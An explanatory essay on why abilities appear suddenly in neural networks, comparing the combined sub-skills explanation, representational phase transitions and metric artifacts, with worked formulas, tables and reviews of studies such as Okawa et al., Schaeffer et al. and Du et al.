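# Why abilities appear suddenly in neural networks: combined sub-skills, phase transitions in representations, and the evidence for each

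## Sudden gains in ability and the explanations on offer

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Networks usually improve gradually as developers enlarge them, supply more training data or train them for longer. On some tasks, however, performance stays at the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes or training steps, then rises steeply over a narrow one. Researchers call these sharp transitions emergent abilities, breakthroughs or phase transitions, and disagree about their cause. The two leading explanations are that the task may need several skills at once, and that the network's internal encoding of its input may reorganise abruptly.

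### How a network learns

A training run begins with random weights. At each step the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a number that measures the error in those predictions. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Their usual loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 0.11 when p = 0.9, so the loss reflects small improvements that a count of right answers would not show. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 8 matches the uncertainty of a random guess among eight tokens.

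Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a training run. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, which sets the initial weights or the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights and sometimes with different abilities.

Most large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and in each layer several attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes proportions that sum to one over that position and the earlier ones, then mixes the information from those positions in those proportions. The proportions are the head's attention pattern, and the head computes them anew for each input. The resulting activity inside the network is its representation of the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues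 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the study of representations to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units.

Sudden gains in ability are puzzling because the models' average loss falls smoothly as they scale. A scaling law is an empirical formula, usually a power law, that gives the loss as a function of model size, data or compute (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs). Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that scaling curves for cross-entropy loss span more than seven orders of magnitude.

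### Three curves that look alike

A scaling curve plots performance across separately trained models of increasing size or compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 family of 2020, for instance, had eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. If the seventh fails a test and the eighth passes, the curve jumps, even though the eighth may have acquired the ability gradually during training. The jump can also depend on chance, because researchers usually train one model per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds and found that the same task gave a smooth scaling curve with one seed and an abrupt one with another.

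A training curve follows one network through its checkpoints, so a jump in the curve reflects a change in that network during training. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and, much later, begins to succeed on new ones.

Performance can also be plotted against the amount of training data, with model size held constant. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned a grammatical rule only once the training data passed a threshold frequency, with parameters and compute unchanged. They don't plot such curves themselves because many model families used the same number of training examples at every size. Every GPT-3 model, for example, was trained on 300 billion tokens. In most of these families, compute and parameters rise together, so a jump in performance plotted against one also appears when it is plotted against the other.

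To compare models on a common scale, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plots performance on 74 tasks against compute, training tokens, training steps and perplexity on held-out text. On six tasks with sudden gains, accuracy climbed steeply once perplexity fell below 8. In the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the perplexity gap between right and wrong answer options began to widen at the same point. This suggests that perplexity may be a better guide than model size to when a transition occurs. Wei and colleagues, who make a similar plot, warn that the close link between perplexity and compute may not hold if model design changes.

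### Emergent abilities and breakthroughness

Wei and colleagues gave the standard definition, which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' performance would not have predicted it. Performance is "near-random until a certain critical threshold of scale is reached" and then rises well above random. All their examples come from models from 2020 to 2022 that are now obsolete, so the numbers are of historical interest.

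The first example tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The models saw a few worked examples in the prompt and received no further training. GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, the level of its 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA rose sharply at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters. The second example, Word in Context, tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design, later exceeded chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

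The gaps in compute between models limit how precisely we can tell how sudden these rises were. The GPT-3 model just below the 13-billion-parameter one used about half its compute, so the arithmetic rise began within a narrow interval. The interval is much wider for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. DeepMind's Gopher performed at chance with 7 billion parameters and well above it with 280 billion, but the larger model used about 43 times as much compute. For Chinchilla, the factor is about 66. A gradual rise across the whole interval would have produced the same two points, since there were no models in between.

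The arithmetic test belongs to BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks that appeared in 2022. Its developers tried to replace judgement by eye with a formula. Let y₁, y₂, … be a task's scores for models in order of size, and let I be the difference between the best and the worst score, positive if the best belongs to a larger model than the worst and negative otherwise. Then

breakthroughness = I ÷ √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

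linearity = I ÷ √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

A single large step affects the mean but not the median. If six models score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 per cent, the median step is 1 and the total gain is 40, which gives a breakthroughness of 40 and a linearity of about 2.5. Scores of 0, 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 give 5 on both measures. Zhao and colleagues use the two measures to pick out their most abrupt and smoothest seeds. A nearly flat start makes breakthroughness very large because the denominator is tiny, while noise among the weak models lowers it. Both measures also depend on the choice of model sizes. Breakthroughness ranks the shapes of curves but does not show what causes them.

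### Two explanations, and what each must account for

The first explanation is that a task may require several sub-skills to work together. If a task needs ten sub-skills and each works half the time, independently of the others, all ten work together about once in a thousand attempts. If each works 90 per cent of the time, the joint rate rises to 35 per cent. Steady improvement in the sub-skills therefore looks like a sudden gain on the task. This idea dates from the start of the debate. BIG-bench's developers reported in 2022 that tasks with breakthroughs often involve several steps or components, or brittle metrics. Wei and colleagues wrote that exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, may disguise "compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and that the same logic may apply to multi-step reasoning.

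They doubted that this fully explained the sudden gains. Abrupt rises also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice, and on three tasks that asked for longer answers the rise persisted under metrics that give partial credit. Both observations are evidence that scoring is not the only cause. They are weaker evidence against the idea that sudden gains occur when a task requires several skills at once, because even a multiple-choice answer can depend on several skills. Zhao and colleagues point out that MMLU requires both knowledge of the subject and an answer in the prescribed format. When two of Wei's co-authors sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, arithmetic had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, and tasks labelled "multi-step" were often flat for every model. This does not rule out the combined-skills explanation, because performance on a task would also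 be flat if models were still weak at all the skills it required. The sorting did not measure those skills separately. Wei and colleagues proposed doing so by building a task out of known sub-tasks and observing how each improves with scale.

The second explanation is that the network's internal representation reorganises over a short range of size, data or training, as water changes its structure when it freezes, and that the new ability depends on the new organisation. Wei and colleagues take the term "phase transition" from Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, who in 1987 predicted sudden changes in large artificial-intelligence systems as the connections among their parts multiplied. Wei and colleagues use it only to describe a dramatic change in behaviour that no one could have foreseen from smaller systems, and they identify no internal quantity that changes. *Emergence* (2025), a survey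 that runs from physics to computer science, credits them with making the comparison "concrete and rigorous". That is too generous, because their definition specifies the shape of a performance curve, and combined sub-skills can also produce that shape. The stronger claim about representations needs evidence from inside networks, such as the studies of attention heads and of small networks trained on modular arithmetic that followed in 2022 and 2023.

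Some researchers hold that the choice of metric creates many of the jumps, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested. Wei and colleagues also mention limited capacity as a simpler possible explanation. A problem that takes a given number of sequential steps may need a network with at least a proportional number of layers.

Any of these accounts has to explain why performance is flat at first, where it begins to rise, and how steeply. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss of the smaller LaMDA models improved with scale while their scores stayed near chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks among them, the probabilities of right and wrong answers at first moved together, then separated at about the scale where accuracy rose. Part of the early improvement in loss therefore did not reflect a better ability to tell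 right answers from wrong ones. A good explanation should identify what was improving and why it did not yet raise scores.

The scale at which performance rises is harder to explain, because it differs between model families. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM exceeded chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, so no single parameter count marks the threshold for those tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. The two leading explanations differ most clearly in what they predict about the steepness of the rise. When a task requires several sub-skills together, steepness should depend on how many it needs and how fast each improves, both of which an experimenter can measure separately. If the rise is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, it should be steeper in larger systems.

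### Why record scores over time are weak evidence

Benchmark records plotted by date also jump, but these jumps should not be counted as further cases, because date is not a control parameter, a quantity that an experimenter varies while holding the rest constant. Developers may change the model's size, its data, its training method and the software around it between one record and the next.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, shows the difficulty. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best official score at release of 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. Scores rose from under 1 to over 60 per cent in six months, which looks like a sharp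 transition.

The same Astra model, however, scored 99.9 per cent that day with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the games). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

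The scoring rule steepens the curve further. The score for each completed level is a human baseline number of actions divided by the model's number, then squared, with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1 per cent, one that needs twice as many scores 25 per cent, and one that matches the baseline scores 100 per cent. Levels come in sequence and later ones carry more weight, so a high score also requires success at every earlier level. The foundation revised the rule soon after release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25 per cent for Opus 4.6 under the original version.

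A fairer comparison uses the same harness for both models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, on the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. The gain is still very large, but scores from two finished models cannot show whether the ability rose suddenly or steadily. Within the games, ARC Prize observed a "binary-like pattern" in which a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it grasps the mechanics. This could reflect a discrete change in what the network has learned, or a chain of inferences that fails if any step is missing. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing a series of checkpoints from a single training run on the same harness.

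## The probability of having every required skill at once

Suppose that a task needs k sub-skills and that, on any one attempt, a model applies skill i correctly with probability pᵢ. If the skills succeed or fail independently of each other, the probability P of completing the task is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

In the earlier example of ten equally strong skills, P rose from 0.001 to 0.35 as each skill went from 0.5 to 0.9. P is 0.028 when each skill is at 0.7, and 0.74 when each is at 0.97. Raising every skill from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore adds less than 3 percentage points to the task score, while the smaller step from 0.9 to 0.97 adds 39.

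The skills must also work on the same attempt. Take ten skills at 0.5 and let the model try ten times. There is a 99 per cent chance that every skill works at least once somewhere in the ten attempts, but only a 1 per cent chance that any single attempt has all ten working together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, state this as an inequality for two subproblems with success rates a₁ and a₂ and two or more attempts K:

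1 − (1 − a₁a₂)^K < [1 − (1 − a₁)^K] × [1 − (1 − a₂)^K]

The left side is the chance that one attempt solves both subproblems, and the right side is the chance that each subproblem is solved in at least one attempt. The inequality holds if the model is as accurate on each subproblem inside the combined task as on its own, and if successes are independent within and between attempts.

### What the argument assumes

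The product of the skills' probabilities describes success on a real task only if the task needs every skill, each skill improves smoothly, the skills succeed or fail independently, using them together adds no difficulty, and the score gives no credit for a partly right answer.

Psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, has long had two ways of modelling a question that draws on several skills. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, set them side by side. The non-compensatory model, which dates from 1978, gives each skill its own S-shaped (logistic) curve and multiplies the results:

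P = product over all skills of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−aₖ(zₖ − bₖ)))

Here zₖ is the learner's level in skill k, bₖ is the difficulty of the question in that skill, and aₖ sets how steeply success depends on the level. The compensatory model adds up the weighted skill levels and puts the sum through a single curve, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. Suppose a learner is two units above the difficulty in one skill and two below in the other, with both slopes equal to one. The product model gives a 10 per cent chance of success, while the compensatory model gives 50 per cent. Tamano and colleagues offer the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x as a question that fits the product model, because a learner who understands only fractions or only equations cannot solve it.

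Test scores rarely show which model is right. Tamano and colleagues cite simulations in which the compensatory model fitted data generated by the non-compensatory model almost as well as the non-compensatory model itself did, especially when the skills were strongly correlated. The two models' predictions differ most for learners who are strong in one skill and weak in another. Scores from a family of language models whose skills all improve together are therefore poor evidence that a task needs every skill. Language models that are strong in some skills and weak in others would provide a better test.

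Researchers who grade language models have begun to borrow these methods. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses an all-or-nothing version, in which a model either has a skill or lacks it and the ideal answer is correct only if the model has every skill the question needs. This is a working assumption chosen with multi-step mathematics in mind. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the skills behind 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, and it named an average of 2.9 per question. For 652 of 780 question-skill pairs, a majority of human annotators agreed that the question required the skill. This supports the idea that ordinary benchmark questions need several skills, though closer to three than ten, and the count depends on how finely the skills are divided. It doesn't establish that the probabilities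 of having each skill multiply to give the probability of a correct answer. The statistical model that Arda and colleagues fit to the scores requires only that more of a skill never lowers the predicted chance of success.

Independence matters because P can differ greatly from the product without it. Whatever the dependence between the skills, P lies within these limits:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ P ≤ the smallest pᵢ

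P reaches its upper limit, the success rate of the weakest skill, when failures coincide as much as possible. It reaches its lower limit when failures overlap as little as possible. For ten skills at 0.97, P can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.97, and independence gives 0.74. For ten skills at 0.9, the range is 0 to 0.9, and independence gives 0.35. Failures probably cluster in practice, since a badly worded or unusual question can make several skills fail at once. If so, P exceeds the product, and the delay is shorter than the simple formula gives.

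Combining skills can also be difficult in itself. Liu and colleagues tested eight reasoning models on 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems, and the models solved both problems in a single run 8.2 per cent of the time on average. Each run had a limit of 10,240 tokens for the two answers together, while the staged version of the test allowed that many for each problem. A low joint score could therefore result from multiplying the success rates for the two problems, from the shared limit, or from both. A network can also master the parts of a task but fail to combine them, as a later section discusses.

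The last condition is all-or-nothing scoring. If ten skills each have a probability of 0.5, averaging them gives a score of 50 per cent, while requiring all ten multiplies the probabilities and gives 0.1 per cent. The same multiplication applies to the tokens of an exact-match answer and to the steps of a long task, which are covered in their own sections.

### How the number of skills changes the curve

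It is tempting to conclude that a task with enough skills will show a sudden jump however gradually each skill improves. The algebra doesn't support this. Let x be the natural logarithm of training compute, and let every skill follow the same logistic curve with slope a and midpoint x₀:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(x − x₀)))

The task score P = pᵏ reaches a chosen level q when p = q^(1/k). Solving for x gives

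x = x₀ + (1/a) × ln[q^(1/k) ÷ (1 − q^(1/k))]

The width of the rise is the distance between the values of x at q = 0.1 and q = 0.9. The delay is the distance from x₀ to the value of x at q = 0.5. The last two columns of the table give both as multiples of compute for the case a = 1.

| Skills | Width, 10% to 90% | Delay of midpoint | Width as a multiple of compute (a = 1) | Delay as a multiple of compute (a = 1) |
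|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39/a | 0 | 81 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.48/a | 1.35/a | 32 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3.20/a | 2.63/a | 24 | 14 |
| 100 | 3.10/a | 4.97/a | 22 | 144 |

As k grows, the width shrinks toward a limit of 3.08/a, while the midpoint keeps moving later, by roughly ln k ÷ a. Most of the narrowing happens by the third skill. The curve's maximum slope is a × (k/(k+1))^(k+1), which is 0.25a for one skill and never exceeds 0.37a. Requiring several skills at once can therefore make the rise at most about one and a half times as steep, but it can lengthen the flat stretch without limit.

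Suppose that a task score rises from 10 to 90 per cent when compute doubles. Even if the task required an unlimited number of skills, each skill would have to rise from 10 to 90 per cent within about a 2.7-fold increase in compute. The conjunction argument would then explain one abrupt rise by assuming many others that are almost as abrupt. The number of skills also cannot be determined from the curve alone, because ten skills with slope 1 and a single skill with slope 1.37 produce rises of the same width.

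If each skill's error falls as a power law instead of following a logistic curve, then 1 − p = (C₀/C)^b, where C is compute and C₀ and b are constants. Raising the task score from 10 to 90 per cent then requires 9^(1/b) times as much compute for one skill, 19.6^(1/b) times for ten, and at most 21.9^(1/b) times for any number. With this curve, more skills make the rise slightly broader on a logarithmic axis. The exponent b determines most of the width, while the number of skills, k, mainly determines the position, since the compute needed for a given score grows roughly as k^(1/b).

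*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) can help estimate b. It estimates that once a model performs reasonably on single skills, a tenfold increase in scale brings similar performance on pairs of skills, and another tenfold increase does the same for sets of four. In the power-law version of the product, a tenfold increase in scale for each doubling of k corresponds to b of about 0.3. The success rate on a ten-skill task would then need about 20,000 times more compute to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, which few people would call sudden. The conversion is rough, because the theory has its own measure of performance and doesn't multiply success rates. But both calculations imply that models learn tasks requiring more skills later, and neither predicts a jump in task performance when the skills themselves improve slowly.

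### An experiment with coloured shapes

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) built a task whose sub-skills they could measure separately. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on 5,000 small pictures of single objects. Each object was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, and a three-digit code specified these attributes. The training set contained four of the eight combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The researchers then gave the models the codes for the other four. Three of these differed from the nearest training combination in one attribute, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, differed in two.

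After each training epoch (one pass through the data), the model generated 50 images for every code. Three linear probes, simple classifiers trained for this task, classified each image's shape, colour and size. The probes made no errors on held-out images from the original data. The paper's main text defines the score as the product of the three probes' probabilities, while the appendix counts an image as correct only if all three attributes match the code. Under either rule, an image with one wrong attribute gets a low score or zero.

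Combinations appeared in order of their distance from the training set. Rough shapes and sizes were visible by the 4th epoch, but until about the 10th the model drew nearly everything in red, the more common colour in the training data. Around the 20th epoch it began to produce blue objects one attribute away from the training classes. Small blue triangles followed at around the 40th, and their score rose suddenly. When Okawa and colleagues averaged the three attribute scores instead of multiplying them, progress on the same images looked smooth. Combinations still appeared in order of distance when they removed the network's global attention layers and when they added background colour as a fourth attribute.

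From this they proposed that the sudden gains of large networks are "partially driven by the task's compositionality", but they warned against applying results from such a simple system directly to large models.

The evidence for multiplication is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The score requires all three attributes by definition, so arithmetic alone would make it lag behind the average in any system where the attributes improved at different times. The experiment does show the order in which combinations appeared and a separate curve for each attribute.

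Those separate curves suggest a different cause for the jump, a sudden rise in colour accuracy. For small blue triangles, Okawa and colleagues found that colour remained weak until the final stage of training and held back the whole combination. If shape and size are already perfect and colour has accuracy c, the product is c and the average is (2 + c)/3. A sudden rise in c from 0 to 1 then takes the product from 0 to 1 but the average only from 0.67 to 1, so the average looks smooth because the two finished attributes dilute the change. Multiplication explains why early progress on shape and size raised the product so little, but not why the model learned blue so late and so quickly. The scarcity of blue in the training data is a plausible reason for the delay.

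Two more results from the same system count against the assumptions behind the product. The researchers varied the number of training pictures in one class from 0 to 300. The model learned to change colour after about ten examples, but it learned to change shape only after the number of examples passed a critical value, so a single attribute can have its own threshold. In another run, one value of the second attribute appeared in training only on triangles, and the model went on to draw triangles when the code specified circles. It had learned the attributes in a form it could not freely recombine, and further training on the missing combinations generally failed to correct this.

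### Does the toy model sharpen?

Okawa and colleagues support their hypothesis with a simple calculation. Suppose that there are n basic abilities, that at each time step the model has a probability p of learning any given one, and that it never forgets. If learning is independent across abilities, the chance of having all n by step t is

P(t) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)ⁿ

They describe the resulting curves as much sharper for larger n, but whether they are depends on how one measures sharpness. Let t₁₀ and t₉₀ be the steps at which P reaches 10 and 90 per cent. The ratio t₉₀/t₁₀ does not depend on p. The table gives the steps, rounded, for p = 0.01.

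| Abilities | t₁₀ | t₉₀ | t₉₀/t₁₀ | t₉₀ − t₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 229 | 21.9 | 219 |
| 10 | 157 | 454 | 2.9 | 296 |
| 100 | 376 | 682 | 1.8 | 306 |

The ratio falls steeply, so the curves do sharpen on a logarithmic time axis. Measured in training steps, however, the rise lengthens from 219 steps to about 306. The ratio shrinks because the rise starts later. This delay grows only with the logarithm of n, as the paper also derives. The paper concludes from this that long training could bring an explosion of combined abilities, since each further stretch of training makes much larger combinations feasible.

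P(t) is the fraction of imagined training runs in which the model has all n abilities at time t. In any one run, each ability is either absent or fully present, so the combined ability appears suddenly when the model learns the last one. This would look sudden even for n = 1. The toy model therefore assumes abrupt learning of each ability, but combining smoothly improving skills was meant to explain sudden jumps without that assumption.

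The sharpness of the combined rise also depends heavily on the skills having equal learning rates. Suppose that nine of ten skills each have a probability of 0.1 of being learned at each step, and the tenth has a probability of 0.01. The combined curve then rises from 10 per cent at step 24 to 90 per cent at step 229, so the ratio between the two steps is 9.5 instead of 2.9. After the early steps, the combined curve nearly coincides with that of the slow skill. The rise is late and steep only if several skills are learned at about the same time. When one lags far behind, as colour did for the small blue triangles, the task score mostly follows that skill.

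### Faces, and skills that interfere

Okawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 photographs of celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes. Combinations one attribute away from the training set generally improved before the one that was two away, but one unseen combination improved before the training classes themselves, which the researchers attribute to the gender imbalance in the photographs. Not every combination reached full accuracy within the training time. The measurements were also noisier, because the classifiers that judged the images were right 96 per cent of the time for gender, 86 per cent for expression and 95 per cent for hair colour. If their errors were independent, even flawless images would pass all three checks only 78 per cent of the time. The face experiment supports the claim about order, with exceptions,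 but provides little evidence about how sharply accuracy rises.

*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from an overlapping team, examined whether a network learns its concepts smoothly and independently. It analysed networks that learn to reproduce their input, with each concept represented by a separate direction in the data. In a one-layer network with small initial weights, progress on concept k follows 1 − exp(−aₖt), where aₖ is larger for concepts with a stronger signal or more varied examples. This is the same curve as in the toy model, and each concept follows it independently of the others. In a two-layer network, the concepts interact. Connections that at first improve the output for an unseen combination shrink again as the strongest concept grows, so the error can fall, rise and fall again. Yang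 and colleagues observed the same reversal in a diffusion model trained on size and colour. A product of steadily rising probabilities cannot fall, so at least one of the two assumptions, smooth improvement and independence, fails in this system.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, recorded colour and size accuracy separately, so multiplying them cannot create the jump. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then requested small blue ones. The outputs first drifted towards one of the training classes, then turned sharply towards the correct combination. At about 6,000 training steps, the researchers could consistently obtain small blue circles in all five runs, either by adjusting the network's internal activity or by exaggerating the colour values in the input. Ordinary inputs worked only from about 8,000 steps,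 and only in some runs. Before the turn, none of the methods worked. Park and colleagues take this as a sign of a phase transition in the network's ability to vary the two attributes separately.

A defender of the conjunction argument could reply that responding to the ordinary input is one more required skill, which some runs acquired late and others never did. This reply fits the data, but it adds a factor to the product after the result is known. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) points out that we may not know how to divide many real tasks into predictable parts before we have solved them. The product makes a testable prediction only when researchers name the skills and measure them before the task score begins to rise.

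## When the scoring rule creates the jump

Exact-match scoring also multiplies probabilities, one for each token of the answer. Suppose an answer has five digits, each a single token, and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 0.6, the chance of getting the whole answer right is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. If it is 0.9, the chance is about 0.59. Between those two probabilities, the average number of wrong digits per answer falls from 2 to 0.5. If the probability is only 0.2, the model gets about 3 answers in 10,000 right, and a test of 1,000 questions has a 73 per cent chance of recording no correct answers.

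Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the published jumps probably arise in this way. They assume that the loss on each token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, which we can write as (c/N)^a with positive constants c and a. The probability of a correct token is then exp(−(c/N)^a), and for an answer of L tokens

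exact-match accuracy = exp(−L × (c/N)^a)

expected number of wrong tokens = L × [1 − exp(−(c/N)^a)]

They concede that tokens are not independent, but find that the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves. Jumps also look sharper because a test set cannot measure success rates much below one divided by its number of questions, and because researchers often have few large models, which leaves few points on the upper part of the curve.

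The formula explains the flat start better than it explains a narrow rise. Like extra skills, extra tokens in the answer mainly move the rise towards larger models without making it narrower. If accuracy climbs from 10 to 90 per cent within a tenfold increase in parameters, the loss on the answer's tokens must fall to about a twentieth of its starting value over that range. The model is then already improving rapidly, although exact match hides the improvement until late.

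Multiple-choice accuracy gives a question a score of 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, a rise in the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore changes the score from 0 to 1, so the score on a single question can jump however slowly the probabilities move. The average score over many questions rises sharply only if the right option becomes the most probable on many of them at about the same scale.

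### Re-scored arithmetic, a survey and some deliberate jumps

The first of the 2023 paper's three tests used the four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, that were then available through OpenAI's public interface. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and the improvement became smooth. When they kept accuracy as the metric but generated more test questions, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as the formula predicts.

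The result with more questions is more convincing because it keeps the original metric. Edit distance can improve for reasons that have little to do with learning to add. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a model can often guess the first digit from their rough size. A model could learn both patterns gradually but learn to carry late and suddenly, and its edit distance might still improve fairly smoothly.

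For the second test, they surveyed BIG-bench with the breakthroughness formula. At most 5 of the suite's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible jump. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39, and more than 92 per cent of them fell under two metrics, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps would fall under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues point out in reply that BIG-bench often scores one task by several metrics, so a real change in ability should have appeared under the others as well. They also warn that some jumps may be due to chance, given at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, though these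 figures multiply to 88,000.)

They also re-scored Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs are public. On tasks where multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, they replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. The jumps disappeared, although a later group disputed what this meant.

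In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the same networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single images, but showed a jump when the score required every image in a short sequence to be classified correctly. A third set of networks gave the same result on handwritten digits. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but they cannot establish that metrics produced the jumps in language models. The paper is inconsistent on this point. One passage calls metric choice "likely wholly responsible"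 for emergent abilities, while the discussion says that nothing in the paper rules out real ones.

### Tokens of the answer and skills of the task

The product over tokens has the same algebra as the product over skills, but the two respond differently to a change of metric. For a five-digit answer, a researcher can count correct digits and recover the smooth curve from the same outputs. But suppose a multiple-choice question requires a model to recall the boiling points of two liquids, convert one from Fahrenheit to Celsius and compare them. The answer is a single letter, so there are no intermediate tokens to score, and the probability of the right letter already depends on all the skills together. A softer metric cannot separate the skills, so the experimenter has to test each one with its own questions.

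In a 2023 essay on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares the metric argument to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump gets steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply once the jump nears one metre. Measuring the jump's height shows gradual progress, but the athlete still has to clear one metre to succeed. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves disappear under other metrics, but he rejects the conclusion that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, succeed only if every part does.

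Wei argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any scheme giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to keep reporting exact match, but it doesn't explain what causes a jump. His second argument does bear on the cause, because it points to a BIG-bench task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, where the cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink. He adds that a smooth substitute metric would matter a great deal if it could predict when the exact-match score would rise, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that any could.

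### Thresholds under continuous metrics

The most direct challenge came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens. Current models are far stronger, so the thresholds they found are of historical interest.

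When Du and colleagues plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. The other four benchmarks were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three large models stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9, close to the value of 8 in the earlier study of training trajectories. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two groups used different text and different tokens.

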